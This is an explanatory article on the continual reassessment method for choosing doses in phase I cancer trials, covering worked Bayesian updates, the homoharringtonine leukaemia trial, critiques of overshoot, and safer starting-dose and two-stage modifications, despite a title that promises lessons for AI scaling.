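# Safety Modifications to the Continual Reassessment Method and Their Lessons for AI Scaling

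## How the continual reassessment method of 1990 chose doses

The continual reassessment method (CRM) is a statistical procedure for choosing doses in the first human trials of a new cancer drug. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher (1990), in *Continual reassessment method*, proposed it as an alternative to the fixed rules that most such trials followed. The CRM uses a simple curve to relate the dose to the risk of severe side effects. The trial team refits the curve after every patient and gives the next patient the dose whose estimated risk is closest to a rate chosen in advance. Within a few years, critics objected that these estimates could go beyond what the evidence supported, and statisticians added a series of safety restrictions. Companies that train AI systems face a similar decision when they scale up a model based on a forecast of what the larger one will do.

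### What a phase I trial has to find

In a phase I trial, doctors look for a dose to use in later trials, which test whether the drug works. They generally assume that a higher dose of a cell-killing cancer drug brings both more benefit and more harm. O'Quigley and Conaway (2010), in *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs*, write that a drug with no toxic side effects should not be expected to have a therapeutic effect, though they allow that immunotherapy may be an exception. Doctors therefore have to raise the dose during the trial. Raising it too fast exposes patients to excessive toxicity, but raising it too slowly denies patients the chance of a dose that might help them, which Rubinstein and Simon call the fundamental conflict of phase I in *Phase I Clinical Trial Design*.

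Dosing decisions depend on dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs), the side effects that the protocol, the trial's written plan, defines in advance as too severe to accept. Doctors record only whether each patient had one. The protocol also fixes an ordered set of doses, called dose levels, which need not be evenly spaced. In the traditional scheme, the second level is double the first, the third is 67% above the second, and the later increases are 50%, 40% and finally 33%. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of 197 phase I trials in which the median number of dose levels was five. A cohort is the group of patients who receive one dose before the team decides on the next.

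The target toxicity rate, θ, is the share of patients with a DLT that the trial accepts at the dose it seeks. According to Wheeler and colleagues, investigators often set it between 20% and 35%, and occasionally as high as 40%. The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the available dose d whose true DLT rate, R(d), is closest to the target, meaning the one with the smallest |R(d) − θ|. If the target is 20%, a dose that causes DLTs in 10% of patients and a dose that causes them in 30% are equally close. O'Quigley and Conaway describe each patient as having a threshold dose, at or above which a DLT occurs. The DLT rate at a given dose is then the share of patients whose threshold is at or below that dose.

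### The rule that the CRM was meant to replace

In the traditional 3+3 design, doctors first treat three patients at the lowest dose. If none of them has a DLT, the next three patients receive the next higher dose. If exactly one has a DLT, three more patients receive the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of those three has a DLT. If two or more patients at a dose have a DLT, escalation stops, and the next lower dose becomes the MTD once six patients have received it with no more than one DLT.

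The 3+3 rule needs no statistician and no assumption about the shape of the dose-toxicity curve. But Storer (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Phase I Clinical Trials*, complained a year before the CRM appeared that nothing in the design makes it stop near the dose that a third of patients cannot tolerate, or near any other percentile. In his calculations for a steep curve, 38.5% of trials stopped at a dose with a true DLT rate of 27%, and 40.4% stopped one level higher, at a rate of 50%. On a shallow curve with closely spaced levels and a start at the bottom, the middle half of trials stopped at doses with true rates between about 15% and 27%. The dose judged tolerable in a 3+3 trial thus depends a good deal on where the levels lie.

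Part of the reason is that the rule tests so few patients at each dose. Rubinstein and Simon point out that three patients without a DLT rule out, with 90% confidence, only true rates above 55%. The rule works well at the extremes, with a 91% chance of passing a dose at which 10% of patients have a DLT and a 92% chance of halting at one where 60% do. Between those rates, its decisions are close to random. The same calculation gives a 71% chance of moving on from a dose with a true rate of 20%, and a 49% chance from a dose with a rate of 30%. The rule also discards information, because each decision depends only on patients at the current dose. It is also slow, so many patients receive doses far too low to be likely to work.

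Storer proposed fitting a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, to the results after the trial and reading the MTD off the curve. The 1990 paper went further by using a fitted curve to choose the doses while the trial was still running.

### The argument for the best current estimate

O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher presented the CRM as an attempt to reconcile the needs of a dose-finding experiment with the ethical demands of ordinary medical practice. O'Quigley and Conaway explain the reasoning at greater length. Nobody knows the dose-toxicity relationship at the start, so some patients will inevitably get too much of the drug and some too little. The objection to the standard designs is that they give the wrong dose to more patients than necessary, more often too little than too much. Trial participants are patients as well as sources of data, and they have a claim to the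 best treatment the trial can offer. If the MTD is the best dose, the team should give each new patient the level it would name as the MTD if the trial ended that day.

This gives each patient's treatment the same aim as the whole study. Sweeting, Mander and Sabin (2013) call it a "patient gain" philosophy in *bcrm*, a paper on software for such trials. It also makes statistical sense, because patients treated near the MTD supply information where the trial needs it. The rest of the curve stays poorly known, but O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher held that its shape is of little interest in these trials. The model only has to be roughly right near the target.

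The ethical argument has a gap, however. Even if the MTD is the best dose for a patient, the current *estimate* of the MTD need not be the best dose to give, because the estimate may be wrong. A dose that is too high can threaten the patient's life, while one that is too low reduces the chance of benefit. The problem may be small late in a trial, when the estimate is based on twenty outcomes, but for the first patient the estimate is a guess that the investigators made before anyone had taken the drug.

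### The steps of the original method

The investigators first write down the DLT probability they expect at each dose level, a list called the skeleton. The skeleton in the 1990 paper was 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 over six levels (reproduced in Zhang, Braun and Taylor, 2012, *Adaptive prior variance calibration in the Bayesian continual reassessment method*).

The second ingredient is a curve with one adjustable number, a. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher used the hyperbolic tangent:

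p = [(tanh x + 1) / 2]^a

Here p is the probability of a DLT and x is a label for the dose level. The statistician calculates the labels so that the curve matches the skeleton when a equals 1. The formula does not use the dose in milligrams. In practice, the curve raises each skeleton value to the power a. If a is 2, the drug is safer than expected and the DLT rate at the third level drops from 0.20 to 0.04. If a is 0.5, that rate rises to 0.45.

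The method describes the whole dose-toxicity curve with a single parameter. O'Quigley and Conaway defend this simplification by arguing that a design which gathers its patients at one dose can measure only the DLT rate at that dose well, which leaves no data to estimate a second parameter. The drawback is that all the estimates move together. A single outcome at the third dose level changes the estimate at the sixth, where nobody has received the drug, only because the formula links the two.

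The third component is the prior, a probability distribution that expresses how unsure the investigators are about the parameter a before the trial. The paper suggested the exponential density e^(−a), whose mean of 1 agrees with the skeleton, and judged it satisfactory for simple trials with no more than six doses. Other statisticians later used it in different set-ups, where O'Quigley and Conaway concede that the results "can be alarming".

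The choice of prior affects the results even with six doses. Zhang and colleagues simulated 25-patient trials of a drug much safer than its skeleton predicted, so that the true MTD was the sixth level rather than the third. With the 1990 skeleton and the exponential prior, 29% of trials ended at the sixth level and 65% at the fifth. A prior with four times the variance raised the correct share to 61%. When the true MTD was the fourth level, closer to the skeleton's prediction, the wider prior was correct in 47% of trials, compared with 56% for the exponential prior. So although the exponential prior looked suitably vague, it still limited how far the estimates moved from the skeleton, and how much this mattered depended on how wrong the skeleton was.

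Then the trial starts. The first patient receives the level whose skeleton value is closest to the target. When the outcome is known, the statistician replaces the prior with a posterior distribution by Bayes' theorem:

posterior(a) = prior(a) × L(a) / ∫ prior(u) × L(u) du

The likelihood L(a) is the probability of the results so far if a were the true value. Each patient with a DLT contributes a factor of p and each patient without one contributes 1 − p, where p is taken at the dose that patient received. The integral in the denominator rescales the product so that the total probability is 1. Values of a that make the observed outcomes more likely gain weight relative to the others.

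The 1990 procedure plugs the mean of this posterior into the curve to estimate the DLT rate at every level. The next patient gets the level whose estimate is closest to the target. O'Quigley and Conaway describe an alternative that averages the curve over the entire posterior, and say that the 1990 paper used the posterior mean mainly to save computation.

The cycle repeats until a preset number of patients, 20 to 25, have completed the trial. The MTD is the dose level the next patient would have received.

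Later modifications restricted three features of this procedure. The first patient receives the prior guess of the MTD, which may be well above the lowest dose level. The model is refitted after each patient, so one person's outcome can change the dose. The next dose may be any level, however far from those already tried. Garrett-Mayer (2005), in *Understanding the Continual Reassessment Method for Dose Finding Studies*, reports that the starting dose and the possibility of large jumps drew most of the safety concerns.

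### One update by hand

A small example makes the size of the steps visible. Rubinstein and Simon give a skeleton for six levels, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.70, which Goodman and colleagues used with a logistic curve in place of the hyperbolic tangent:

p = exp(3 + a·x) / (1 + exp(3 + a·x))

The prior is again exponential with mean 1, and the target is 20%. Setting a to 1 and solving for x gives the labels. Brock's *Continual Reassessment Method*, a guide to dose-finding software, gives the solution as x = ln(p / (1 − p)) − 3, which turns a skeleton value of 0.20 into a label of −4.39. All six labels are negative, so a larger a means a safer drug.

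Before the trial, the mean of a is 1, so the estimates equal the skeleton. The estimate for level 3 equals the target, so the first patient receives that dose.

Suppose that this patient has no DLT. For a given a, the probability of that outcome is 1 / (1 + exp(3 − 4.39a)), which is 0.16 if a is 0.3, 0.80 if a is 1, and more than 0.99 if a is 2. Multiplying the prior e^(−a) by this probability shifts weight away from small values of a, which correspond to a dangerous drug. The posterior mean is the area under a times this product (0.834, by numerical integration) divided by the area under the product itself (0.536), which gives 1.555.

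If the patient does have a DLT, the likelihood is 1 minus the one above. Subtracting each of the corresponding areas from 1 gives 0.166 and 0.464, and their ratio, 0.358, is the mean. Putting each mean back into the curve gives the following estimates.

| Level | Skeleton | Label x | Estimate after no DLT | Estimate after a DLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −5.94 | 0.002 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −5.20 | 0.006 | 0.76 |
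| 3 | 0.20 | −4.39 | 0.021 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.35 | −3.62 | 0.067 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.50 | −3.00 | 0.159 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −2.15 | 0.414 | 0.90 |

If the first patient tolerates level 3 without toxicity, the estimate closest to 0.20 is 0.159, at level 5. The second patient therefore skips level 4 and receives a dose that the investigators had expected to harm half of patients. This revision is based on one patient's result, which would occur half the time even if the true toxicity rate at level 3 were 50%.

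After a DLT, the estimates rise just as abruptly. The estimate for level 1 goes from the investigators' initial 5% to 70%. Level 1 is still the closest to the target, and the basic procedure has no rule for stopping, so the second patient receives level 1, two levels below the first patient's dose.

Garrett-Mayer, writing for clinicians, gives an example in which the first update is much smaller, moving the best dose from 4 to 3.9 or 4.2. She adds that the size of the shift depends on the weight of the prior. The prior in the example here has very little weight. Rubinstein and Simon give a 33% prior probability that the true rate at level 3 exceeds 75% and a 20% probability that it is below 5%. Exact calculation from the formula gives 35% and 26%. A distribution this wide provides almost no information about level 3, so one patient can move its mean a long way.

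Plugging in the mean value of a, instead of averaging over its whole distribution, also accounts for much of the jump. The curve at the prior mean gives the first patient a 20% chance of a DLT at level 3, but averaging over the whole prior gives 46%. If the team averages over the posterior after a first patient without a DLT, the estimate for level 3 is 21% and the second patient stays there. With averaged estimates, however, the trial would not have started at level 3, because the estimate for level 1 is already 38% before any data. The plug-in method's initial estimates hide how unsure the investigators were, although Sweeting and colleagues note that one attraction of the method is that these estimates match what the investigators said they believed.

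The size of a dose increase also depends on the choice of curve. With the hyperbolic tangent and the skeleton of the 1990 paper, the integrals have an exact solution. If the first patient is treated at level 3 and has no DLT, the mean of the parameter a becomes 1.38. The estimated rate at level 4 is then 0.19, so the second patient receives level 4, only one level higher. The original CRM therefore does not always skip levels after one patient without a DLT.

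Nothing in the original method prevents it from skipping dose levels. Mander (2011), in *Continual Reassessment Method*, shows a run with the hyperbolic tangent curve, the exponential prior and a slightly different skeleton, in which the first patient starts at the lowest level as a precaution. That patient has no DLT, so the second receives level 3 and has a DLT. The third patient then receives level 2, which the trial had skipped. Treating patients in larger groups does not rule out skipping either. In one of Brock's examples, the unrestricted method skips level 3 after three patients at level 2 have no DLT.

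## Why the original method could escalate too fast

Overshoot means treating patients at doses above the MTD because the model's estimate was higher than the data supported. The 1990 method could cause this in three ways. Because its curve has only one parameter, good results at a low dose lead to low risk estimates at doses that nobody has taken. The investigators' guess before the trial may also be badly wrong. Finally, because the method always aims at the estimated MTD, it puts patients above the true one whenever the estimate is too high. These problems usually occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. In one French leukaemia trial, though, the investigators had guessed well and started at a low dose, and the model's estimate was still higher than the data supported.

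### The homoharringtonine trial

Between 2001 and 2003, doctors in Paris tested a semisynthetic form of homoharringtonine, a plant alkaloid, in patients with advanced acute myeloid leukaemia and related diseases. *A phase I dose-finding and pharmacokinetic study of subcutaneous semisynthetic homoharringtonine (ssHHT)* (Lévy, Zohar and colleagues, 2006) reports the trial cohort by cohort. The trial had five dose levels, 0.5, 1, 3, 5 and 6 mg per square metre of body surface per day (shortened to mg below), and a target toxicity rate of 33%. The skeleton was 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.33 and 0.50.

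The statisticians used the logistic curve and exponential prior from the worked example above. Wheeler and colleagues, who corresponded with the trial's statistician, say that the team chose this set-up after extensive simulations and took the skeleton from Chinese data on the natural form of the drug. The original CRM would have started at 5 mg, where the skeleton equals the target, but the team started at 0.5 mg. The team also departed from the original CRM by treating patients in cohorts of three.

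None of the first three patients had a DLT. This was no surprise, since the skeleton itself gave that outcome an 86% chance (0.95 cubed). The update then runs as follows. The labels for the five levels are −5.94, −5.20, −4.73, −3.71 and −3.00. For a given value of the parameter a, the probability that three patients at the lowest level all avoid a DLT is

L(a) = [1 / (1 + exp(3 − 5.94a))]³

The area under e^(−a) × L(a) is 0.482, and the area under a × e^(−a) × L(a) is 0.821. Dividing the second by the first gives a posterior mean of 1.70, compared with 1 before the trial. Putting 1.70 back into the curve gives estimated DLT rates of 0.001, 0.003, 0.006, 0.035 and 0.11, which match the figures Lévy and colleagues published. The closest to the target of 0.33 is 0.11, at 6 mg, so the rule called for a twelvefold increase in the dose, to a level that the investigators had expected to harm half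 of patients. Even there the estimated rate was only a third of the target, and the rule stopped at 6 mg because that was the highest dose on the list.

Averaging the curve over the whole posterior, instead of plugging in the mean, raises the estimate at 6 mg from 11% to 28%. The estimate at 5 mg becomes 19%, so 6 mg is still the closest to the target. With the hyperbolic tangent curve of the 1990 paper, the plug-in method gives 36% at 6 mg and also selects that dose. Averaging that curve gives 43% at 6 mg and 29% at 5 mg, and so selects 5 mg. All these versions skip 1 and 3 mg based on three patients at 0.5 mg.

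The investigators refused, citing ethical reasons, and gave the next cohort 3 mg. This was still a bold choice, because it raised the dose sixfold and skipped the untested 1 mg level. They followed the model for the rest of the trial.

| Cohort | Dose given (mg) | Patients with a DLT | Estimate at 5 mg | Estimate at 6 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | – | – | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 of 3 | 0.035 | 0.11 |
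| 2 | 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 of 3 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 of 3 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 of 3 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 of 3 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

One patient at 3 mg developed very high blood sugar and fell into a coma. That single DLT among three patients raised the estimated DLT risk at 6 mg from 11% to 55% and lowered the mean of a from 1.70 to 0.93. The team stopped after 18 patients, when its criteria indicated that another cohort would change little, and named 5 mg as the MTD. Four of the 12 patients at that dose had had a DLT. The final estimates imply that a was about 0.96, almost exactly its prior value, so the investigators' original guess had been good and the first update had moved the model away from it.

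Nobody in the trial took 6 mg, so the final estimate of 53% for that dose is also an extrapolation. If it is right, a cohort of three at 6 mg would have been slightly more likely than not to have two or more DLTs.

### What three clean results at a low dose can show

Three patients without a DLT at 0.5 mg are weak evidence about 6 mg. If a is 1, the skeleton is correct and 6 mg causes a DLT in half of patients. The probability of seeing no DLTs in three patients at 0.5 mg is then 86%. If a is 2, 6 mg causes a DLT in only 5% of patients, and the probability of the same result at 0.5 mg rises to almost 100%. The result is therefore only 1.17 times as likely if a is 2 as if a is 1. Yet it lowered the plug-in estimate of the DLT risk at 6 mg from 50% to 11%.

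The fall came from a different part of the prior. An exponential distribution with mean 1 puts 40% of its weight on values of a below about 0.5. For those values, even the lowest dose would cause DLTs in more than half of patients, although the investigators had put that rate at 5%. The three clean results cut the 40% to less than 2%. Removing all values below c from an exponential distribution with mean 1 leaves a distribution with mean c + 1. The trial data did not make so sharp a cut, but their effect was about the same as deleting every value below 0.7, and the mean moved from 1 to 1.7. Results that ruled out high toxicity at 0.5 mg therefore produced a low risk estimate at 6 mg.

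The constant of 3 in the logistic curve also matters. Wheeler and colleagues cite a breast cancer trial in which Morita found that changing this constant moved the greatest prior uncertainty from the lowest dose to the highest. Statisticians can therefore avoid a prior that places so much doubt on the safety of a tiny dose, but they have to check what the prior implies at each dose level, because they can't tell from the skeleton values alone.

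One remedy would be a curve with two parameters, one for its height and one for its steepness, so that results at low doses have less influence on estimates at high doses. Wheeler and colleagues agree that one-parameter models tend to escalate faster and expose patients to a higher risk of DLTs. But with a second parameter, the trial may take longer to reach the MTD and the estimates can be unstable. O'Quigley and Conaway report that in the simulations of the 1990 paper, the one-parameter version worked better in trials of up to about 25 patients, even when a two-parameter curve had generated the data.

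They accept, however, that the simple curve is unreliable far from the doses that most patients received. This is a smaller problem in a trial that starts at the expected MTD. After the first cohort of the leukaemia trial, the only data available came from the lowest dose level, but the decision concerned the highest. Starting low protected the first three patients, but it also meant extrapolating further. If nothing limits the next dose increase, a low start can only delay an overshoot by one cohort.

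### When the guess before the trial is wrong

The Paris investigators could learn from earlier patients. For a drug that nobody has taken, the skeleton comes from animal studies and judgement, yet the original CRM still uses it to choose the first patient's dose.

Under the model's own prior, such a guess can be very unreliable. In the six-level example from Rubinstein and Simon, the prior implies that about one trial in three would start at a dose that harms more than three in four patients. The plug-in rule doesn't account for this uncertainty because it uses only the mean of a, which is 1 whether the investigators are nearly certain or know almost nothing.

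Suppose the true DLT rate at the starting dose is 75%. The first patient will probably have a DLT, and the model will then recommend the lowest level. But there is a 25% chance that the patient has no DLT, in which case the plug-in estimates place the second patient two levels higher. A misleading early result can therefore make a wrong guess worse before anything corrects it. Once a toxicity appears, the method corrects the guess quickly, so most of the harm falls on the first few patients.

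The skeleton may also overestimate a drug's toxicity, as it did by a wide margin in simulations by Zhang and colleagues. Wheeler and colleagues warn that skeleton values too close together slow the escalation, while values too far apart make the trial converge poorly on the MTD.

The leukaemia trial gives some support to the original rule's designers. Had the team started at 5 mg, the first patients would have received the dose that the trial eventually chose. Lévy and colleagues report two complete remissions and one patient whose disease returned to its chronic phase, all at 5 mg. None of the six patients at lower doses did as well. The numbers are small, and if the true response rate were 25% at every dose, six patients in a row would fail to respond about 18% of the time. Still, the results show that a cautious start may give early patients a lower chance of responding, in a group whose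 median survival was 4.2 months.

The traditional 3+3 design would have been even slower. Wheeler and colleagues count nine patients below 5 mg under that design, but this seems low because the DLT at 3 mg would have required three more patients at that level, for a total of 12.

### Aiming at the estimated MTD

Even with a sensible curve and an honest guess, the original rule has a high chance of going over the target. Rubinstein and Simon point out that if patients get the dose expected to produce the target rate, there is a 50% chance, according to the model, that this dose is higher than the one the trial is looking for. This is because an estimate in the middle of the plausible range will be too high about as often as it is too low.

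The 50% figure is exact only when the estimate is the median of the distribution. With the exponential prior, it understates the risk at the start. If the skeleton value at the first dose equals the target, the true rate there exceeds the target whenever a is below 1, which has a 63% probability under an exponential prior with mean 1. In the leukaemia trial, the first cohort's results reduced this kind of risk but did not remove it. When the rule called for 6 mg, the single estimate of the DLT rate at that dose was 11%, but under the model there was still a 40% chance that the true rate was above 33% and a 25% chance that it was above 50%.

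Mozgunov and Jaki (2018), in *Improving Safety of the Continual Reassessment Method via a Modified Allocation Rule*, also criticize rules that choose the dose from a single estimate, because they ignore both the uncertainty in that estimate and the ethical difference between giving too high a dose and too low a dose. In their simulations, a rule that accounted for both picked the correct dose as often, on average, as the original design, with fewer toxic responses. If that holds up, some of the toxicity under the original method did not make it more accurate.

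More data reduce the problem slowly. After 18 patients, 12 of them at the chosen dose, the 95% credible interval for the DLT rate at 5 mg still ran from 15.8% to 58.6%. The target can also lie between two available doses. Wheeler and colleagues describe how the method then moves patients back and forth between a level that is too high and one that is too low. Better estimates do not help in this case, because no available level has the target rate.

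The rule also treats all DLTs as equal. In the leukaemia trial, the coma, a life-threatening lung infection, a skin rash and a case of scalp pain each counted as one DLT. Higher doses may make reactions more severe as well as more common, but a dose-toxicity curve fitted to yes-or-no outcomes captures only the change in frequency. Rubinstein and Simon raise this concern about patients treated two or more levels above the MTD. A design might therefore produce only slightly more DLTs than another and still do much more harm.

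### The dispute over the first simulations

The CRM's inventors based the early case for its safety on simulations that showed no significant increase in DLTs compared with the standard design. Korn, Midthune and colleagues (1994), in *A comparison of two phase I trial designs*, objected that such comparisons had not tested the two designs as doctors would use them. In their own simulations of three dose-toxicity situations, more patients received very high doses with the CRM, and the trials took longer to finish.

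Rubinstein and Simon, who co-wrote that paper, later summarised its finding that the CRM was substantially more likely to treat patients above the MTD, sometimes by two levels or more. They attributed this to giving every patient the currently estimated MTD, especially the first patients, whose dose depends on a model that may reflect little more than the investigators' uncertainty. The CRM also takes longer if each patient's outcome must be known before the next one starts, because 24 patients then need 24 periods of observation, whereas cohorts of three need eight.

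O'Quigley, the first author of the 1990 paper, replied in *Another look at two phase I clinical trial designs* (1999). He argued that both conclusions rested on false assumptions, because Korn and colleagues had simulated a modified version of the CRM rather than the one the 1990 paper defined. He then ran what he considered a correctly specified CRM on the same three situations, with the same performance measures. Both results reversed, with the CRM trials shorter and safer than the standard ones. He said the same held for a very wide class of other situations, which he did not present.

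It is harder to say which modification made the difference. It may have been the prior, since O'Quigley and Conaway warn about using the exponential prior outside simple set-ups. But their example is Møller's 1995 paper, not the one by Korn and colleagues, so the connection is a guess. The curve, starting dose, cohort size and stopping rule could each have mattered too.

The name "CRM" covers designs that carry different risks for early patients. If every value in the six-level skeleton of the earlier worked example is exactly right and the target is 20%, the first patient receives level 3 and has an 80% chance of no DLT. If there is no DLT, the second patient receives level 5 with the logistic curve, where half of patients have a DLT, or level 4 with the hyperbolic tangent, where 35% do. After a DLT, both versions go down to level 1. The second patient's overall risk of a DLT is therefore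 41% with the logistic curve and 29% with the hyperbolic tangent. Both versions use the exponential prior and the plug-in rule, and a statistician could reasonably call either one the CRM.

Both figures are well above the 20% target, even though the example's skeleton contains no error. In a 3+3 trial, the second patient would receive the lowest dose, with a risk of 5%. The example supports the critics on the treatment of the earliest patients. It does not show which design causes more DLTs over a whole trial, because the CRM may later settle at the right level while a 3+3 trial may climb past it.

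The reply shows that the 1994 findings cannot count against every design called a CRM, but it does not show that all such designs are safe. A correctly specified version may be safe in three simulated situations, and in many others, but unsafe when the skeleton is badly wrong in a way the simulations left out. Korn and colleagues had also asked how the method would perform when trial teams used it in practice. If teams commonly choose a different curve or prior from the one in the 1990 paper, the performance of those variants matters to their patients, whatever the correct definition of a CRM is.

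The statisticians on the homoharringtonine trial had experience with the method. One of them, Zohar, wrote a defence of such designs with O'Quigley that appeared in the same year as the trial report. The team had run simulations beforehand, yet the model recommended 6 mg after three patients at 0.5 mg. Averages over many simulated trials can hide a jump like that. The real trial would look excellent if summarised the same way, with 12 of its 18 patients at the dose finally chosen and none above it, because the investigators overruled the recommendation of 6 mg.

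The choice of measure may account for some of the remaining disagreement. *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies* (O'Quigley and Zohar, 2006) calls designs such as the CRM superior because they need fewer patients, reach the MTD after fewer patients and treat a larger share of them at or near it. But a trial that treats patients one at a time can need fewer of them and still take more months. Counting patients treated "near" the MTD also doesn't distinguish one level above it from one level below, the distinction that worried Korn and colleagues.

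## Choosing a safe starting dose and a first stage

A trial team can protect its earliest patients by lowering the first dose and by waiting longer before using the model to choose doses. Neither step requires changing the curve or the prior.

### Three places to start

In the original CRM, the first patient receives the dose initially guessed to be the MTD. Later teams have often started one level below that dose, or at the lowest dose. Wheeler and colleagues recommend starting no higher than the prior MTD, and possibly at the lowest dose.

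The six-level skeleton used earlier (0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.70, with a target of 20%) illustrates what is at stake. In the table, "more toxic" means each level causes as many DLTs as the investigators expected two levels higher. The last column assumes the drug is safer than they thought and the true MTD is level 5.

| First dose | DLT risk if the skeleton is right | DLT risk if the drug is more toxic | Steps to the MTD if it is level 5 |
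|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 (prior MTD) | 20% | 50% | 2 |
| Level 2 | 10% | 35% | 3 |
| Level 1 | 5% | 20% | 4 |

With the more toxic drug, level 1 is the MTD, so only a trial that starts there avoids giving its first patient too high a dose. Starting there also adds two steps to the trial, even when the guess was good.

Starting just below the guessed MTD suits treatments that doctors already know something about. The Viola trial, which combined two existing drugs for leukaemia, began at the third of seven dose levels, one below its prior guess of the MTD. According to Rubinstein and Simon, trials in children usually follow a trial in adults and begin at 80% of the adult dose, because a lower start would under-treat children for little gain in safety. Trials of a drug that no human has taken have no comparable figure to work from.

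### Where the lowest dose comes from

For such a drug, toxicologists start from the dose that kills 10% of mice, measured in milligrams per square metre of body surface. This dose is roughly equal to the human MTD. The first patients receive a tenth of the mouse dose, or a third of the dose that kills 10% of beagles if that is smaller.

The dog figure is included because mouse data alone can be an unsafe guide to the human MTD. Rubinstein and Simon cite a review of about 90 drugs in which this was true for about one drug in five. European investigators generally use rats instead of dogs as the second species, with equivalent safety. One reason mouse data can mislead is that mice and humans metabolize some drugs differently. In a trial of I-Dox, doctors discovered that patients converted the drug into a second toxic compound, which mice do not produce and which reached ten times the blood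 concentration of the original drug.

Goodman and colleagues, who proposed several changes to the CRM in the 1990s, wanted it to begin at this standard initial dose. The first dose then doesn't depend on the skeleton, the curve or the prior, so misjudging any of these cannot raise it. The model would also be a poor guide to the first dose, because in the six-level example the exponential prior makes level 1 almost as likely as level 3 to cause DLTs in more than half of patients.

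The starting dose is not fully independent of the skeleton, because investigators with a new drug often base both on the same animal studies. If the drug produced a toxic compound only in humans, the skeleton would underestimate toxicity and the starting dose would be too high. The tenfold margin would then protect the patients who receive the starting dose, but not those who receive higher doses. In the homoharringtonine trial, the team started at the lowest dose level, and the model recommended the highest for the second cohort.

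### Climbing by rule before the model takes over

A two-stage design makes that second decision without the model. The team raises the dose by a fixed rule until the first DLT, and only then fits the curve and uses it to choose doses. Storer had suggested a similar approach for rule-based trials in 1989, with one patient per level until a DLT and the standard design afterwards. Møller brought the idea to the CRM in 1995, using a variant of the usual up-and-down rules as her first stage. A first stage also limits the problem with the exponential prior that her paper revealed, because the prior doesn't affect the dose until a patient has had a DLT.

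O'Quigley and Shen (1996) needed a first stage for a mathematical reason. They used maximum likelihood, which does without a prior and takes the value of a that makes the observed results most probable. Suppose that three patients at the lowest level have no DLT, and that the skeleton value there is 0.04. If the DLT rate is the skeleton value raised to the power a, the likelihood is

L(a) = (1 − 0.04^a)³

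This expression keeps rising as *a* increases, so it has no maximum. The best fit therefore puts the risk of a DLT at 0% at every dose, and a team that followed it would go straight to the top level. If every patient so far has had a DLT, the fit instead puts the risk at 100% at every dose. The method gives a usable estimate only once the data include at least one patient with a DLT and one without.

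Rubinstein and Simon describe a design by Potter that responds to doubts about building a dose-toxicity model before the drug has been tested in patients. Investigators raise the dose in steps of 50% until the first dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), then build the model from the trial data alone. O'Quigley and Conaway point out that a Bayesian can treat the results of any first stage as a prior based on data from real patients.

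### The 16-patient example of O'Quigley and Shen

O'Quigley and Shen illustrated their method with a simulated trial that had six dose levels and a target DLT rate of 20%. Because it was a simulation, they knew the true DLT rate at each level.

| Level | True rate | Skeleton | Estimate after 9 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.149 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.316 |
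| 4 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.472 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.652 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.775 |

The skeleton was too optimistic. It placed the MTD at level 3, when the true MTD was level 2. The original CRM would have given the first patient a dose with a 45% risk of a DLT. In the two-stage version, patients entered in groups of three from the lowest level. Nobody had a DLT at level 1 or level 2, but two of the three patients at level 3 did, which ended the first stage. The likelihood of all nine results is

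L(a) = (1 − 0.04^a)³ × (1 − 0.07^a)³ × (0.20^a)² × (1 − 0.20^a)

The two DLTs lower a, since a smaller a means a more toxic drug, and the seven results without a DLT raise it. The two effects balance at a = 0.715. Raising each skeleton value to that power gives the last column of the table. The estimate closest to 0.20 is 0.149, so patient 10 received level 2. This patient had no DLT, so a rose to 0.759 and the estimates became 0.133 at level 2 and 0.295 at level 3. Level 2 was still closer to 0.20 and remained so for the rest of the trial.

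After 16 patients, the estimated probability of a DLT at level 2 was 0.212, in line with the two DLTs among the ten patients treated there. The trial found the right level but left its toxicity quite uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39.

To see what the first stage prevented, we can apply the exponential prior and the plug-in rule of 1990 to the same data, starting at level 1 and letting the model choose from the second group onwards. After three patients at level 1 have no DLTs, the posterior mean of a is 1.47. The estimated DLT rates are then 0.09 at level 3 and 0.21 at level 4, so the next three patients go to level 4, where the true rate is 60%. Under the fixed rule, they went to level 2, where the true rate is 22%.

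The climb did not entirely prevent overshoot. Three patients received level 3, one level above the MTD, and two of them had DLTs. If the model is not used until the first DLT, escalation will often pass the MTD before one occurs. In this example, there is a 43% chance that six consecutive patients at levels 1 and 2 all avoid a DLT.

### How fast to climb

Teams can escalate with one patient per level instead of three. The comparison below assumes that the earlier six-level skeleton is exactly right, so level 3 is the MTD, and that both escalations start at level 1 and end at the first DLT.

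| | One patient per level | Three patients per level |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of patients below the MTD | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| Average number of patients above the MTD | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Average number of DLTs | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Chance of reaching level 5 | 44% | 9% |

Escalating one patient at a time gives fewer people doses that are too low, and at most one DLT can occur before the model takes over. But in almost half of trials, at least one patient receives a dose two levels above the MTD (last row).

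O'Quigley and Conaway describe a first stage that uses milder reactions as a warning. Doctors grade each patient's worst reaction from 0 for none to 4 for a DLT. The dose rises after each patient as long as the average grade at the current level is below 2. If the first patient at a level has a grade of 2 or 3, at least one more patient gets the same dose. If later patients have little or no toxicity, the dose starts rising after each patient again, so one early reaction that may have nothing to do with the drug does not slow the whole trial.

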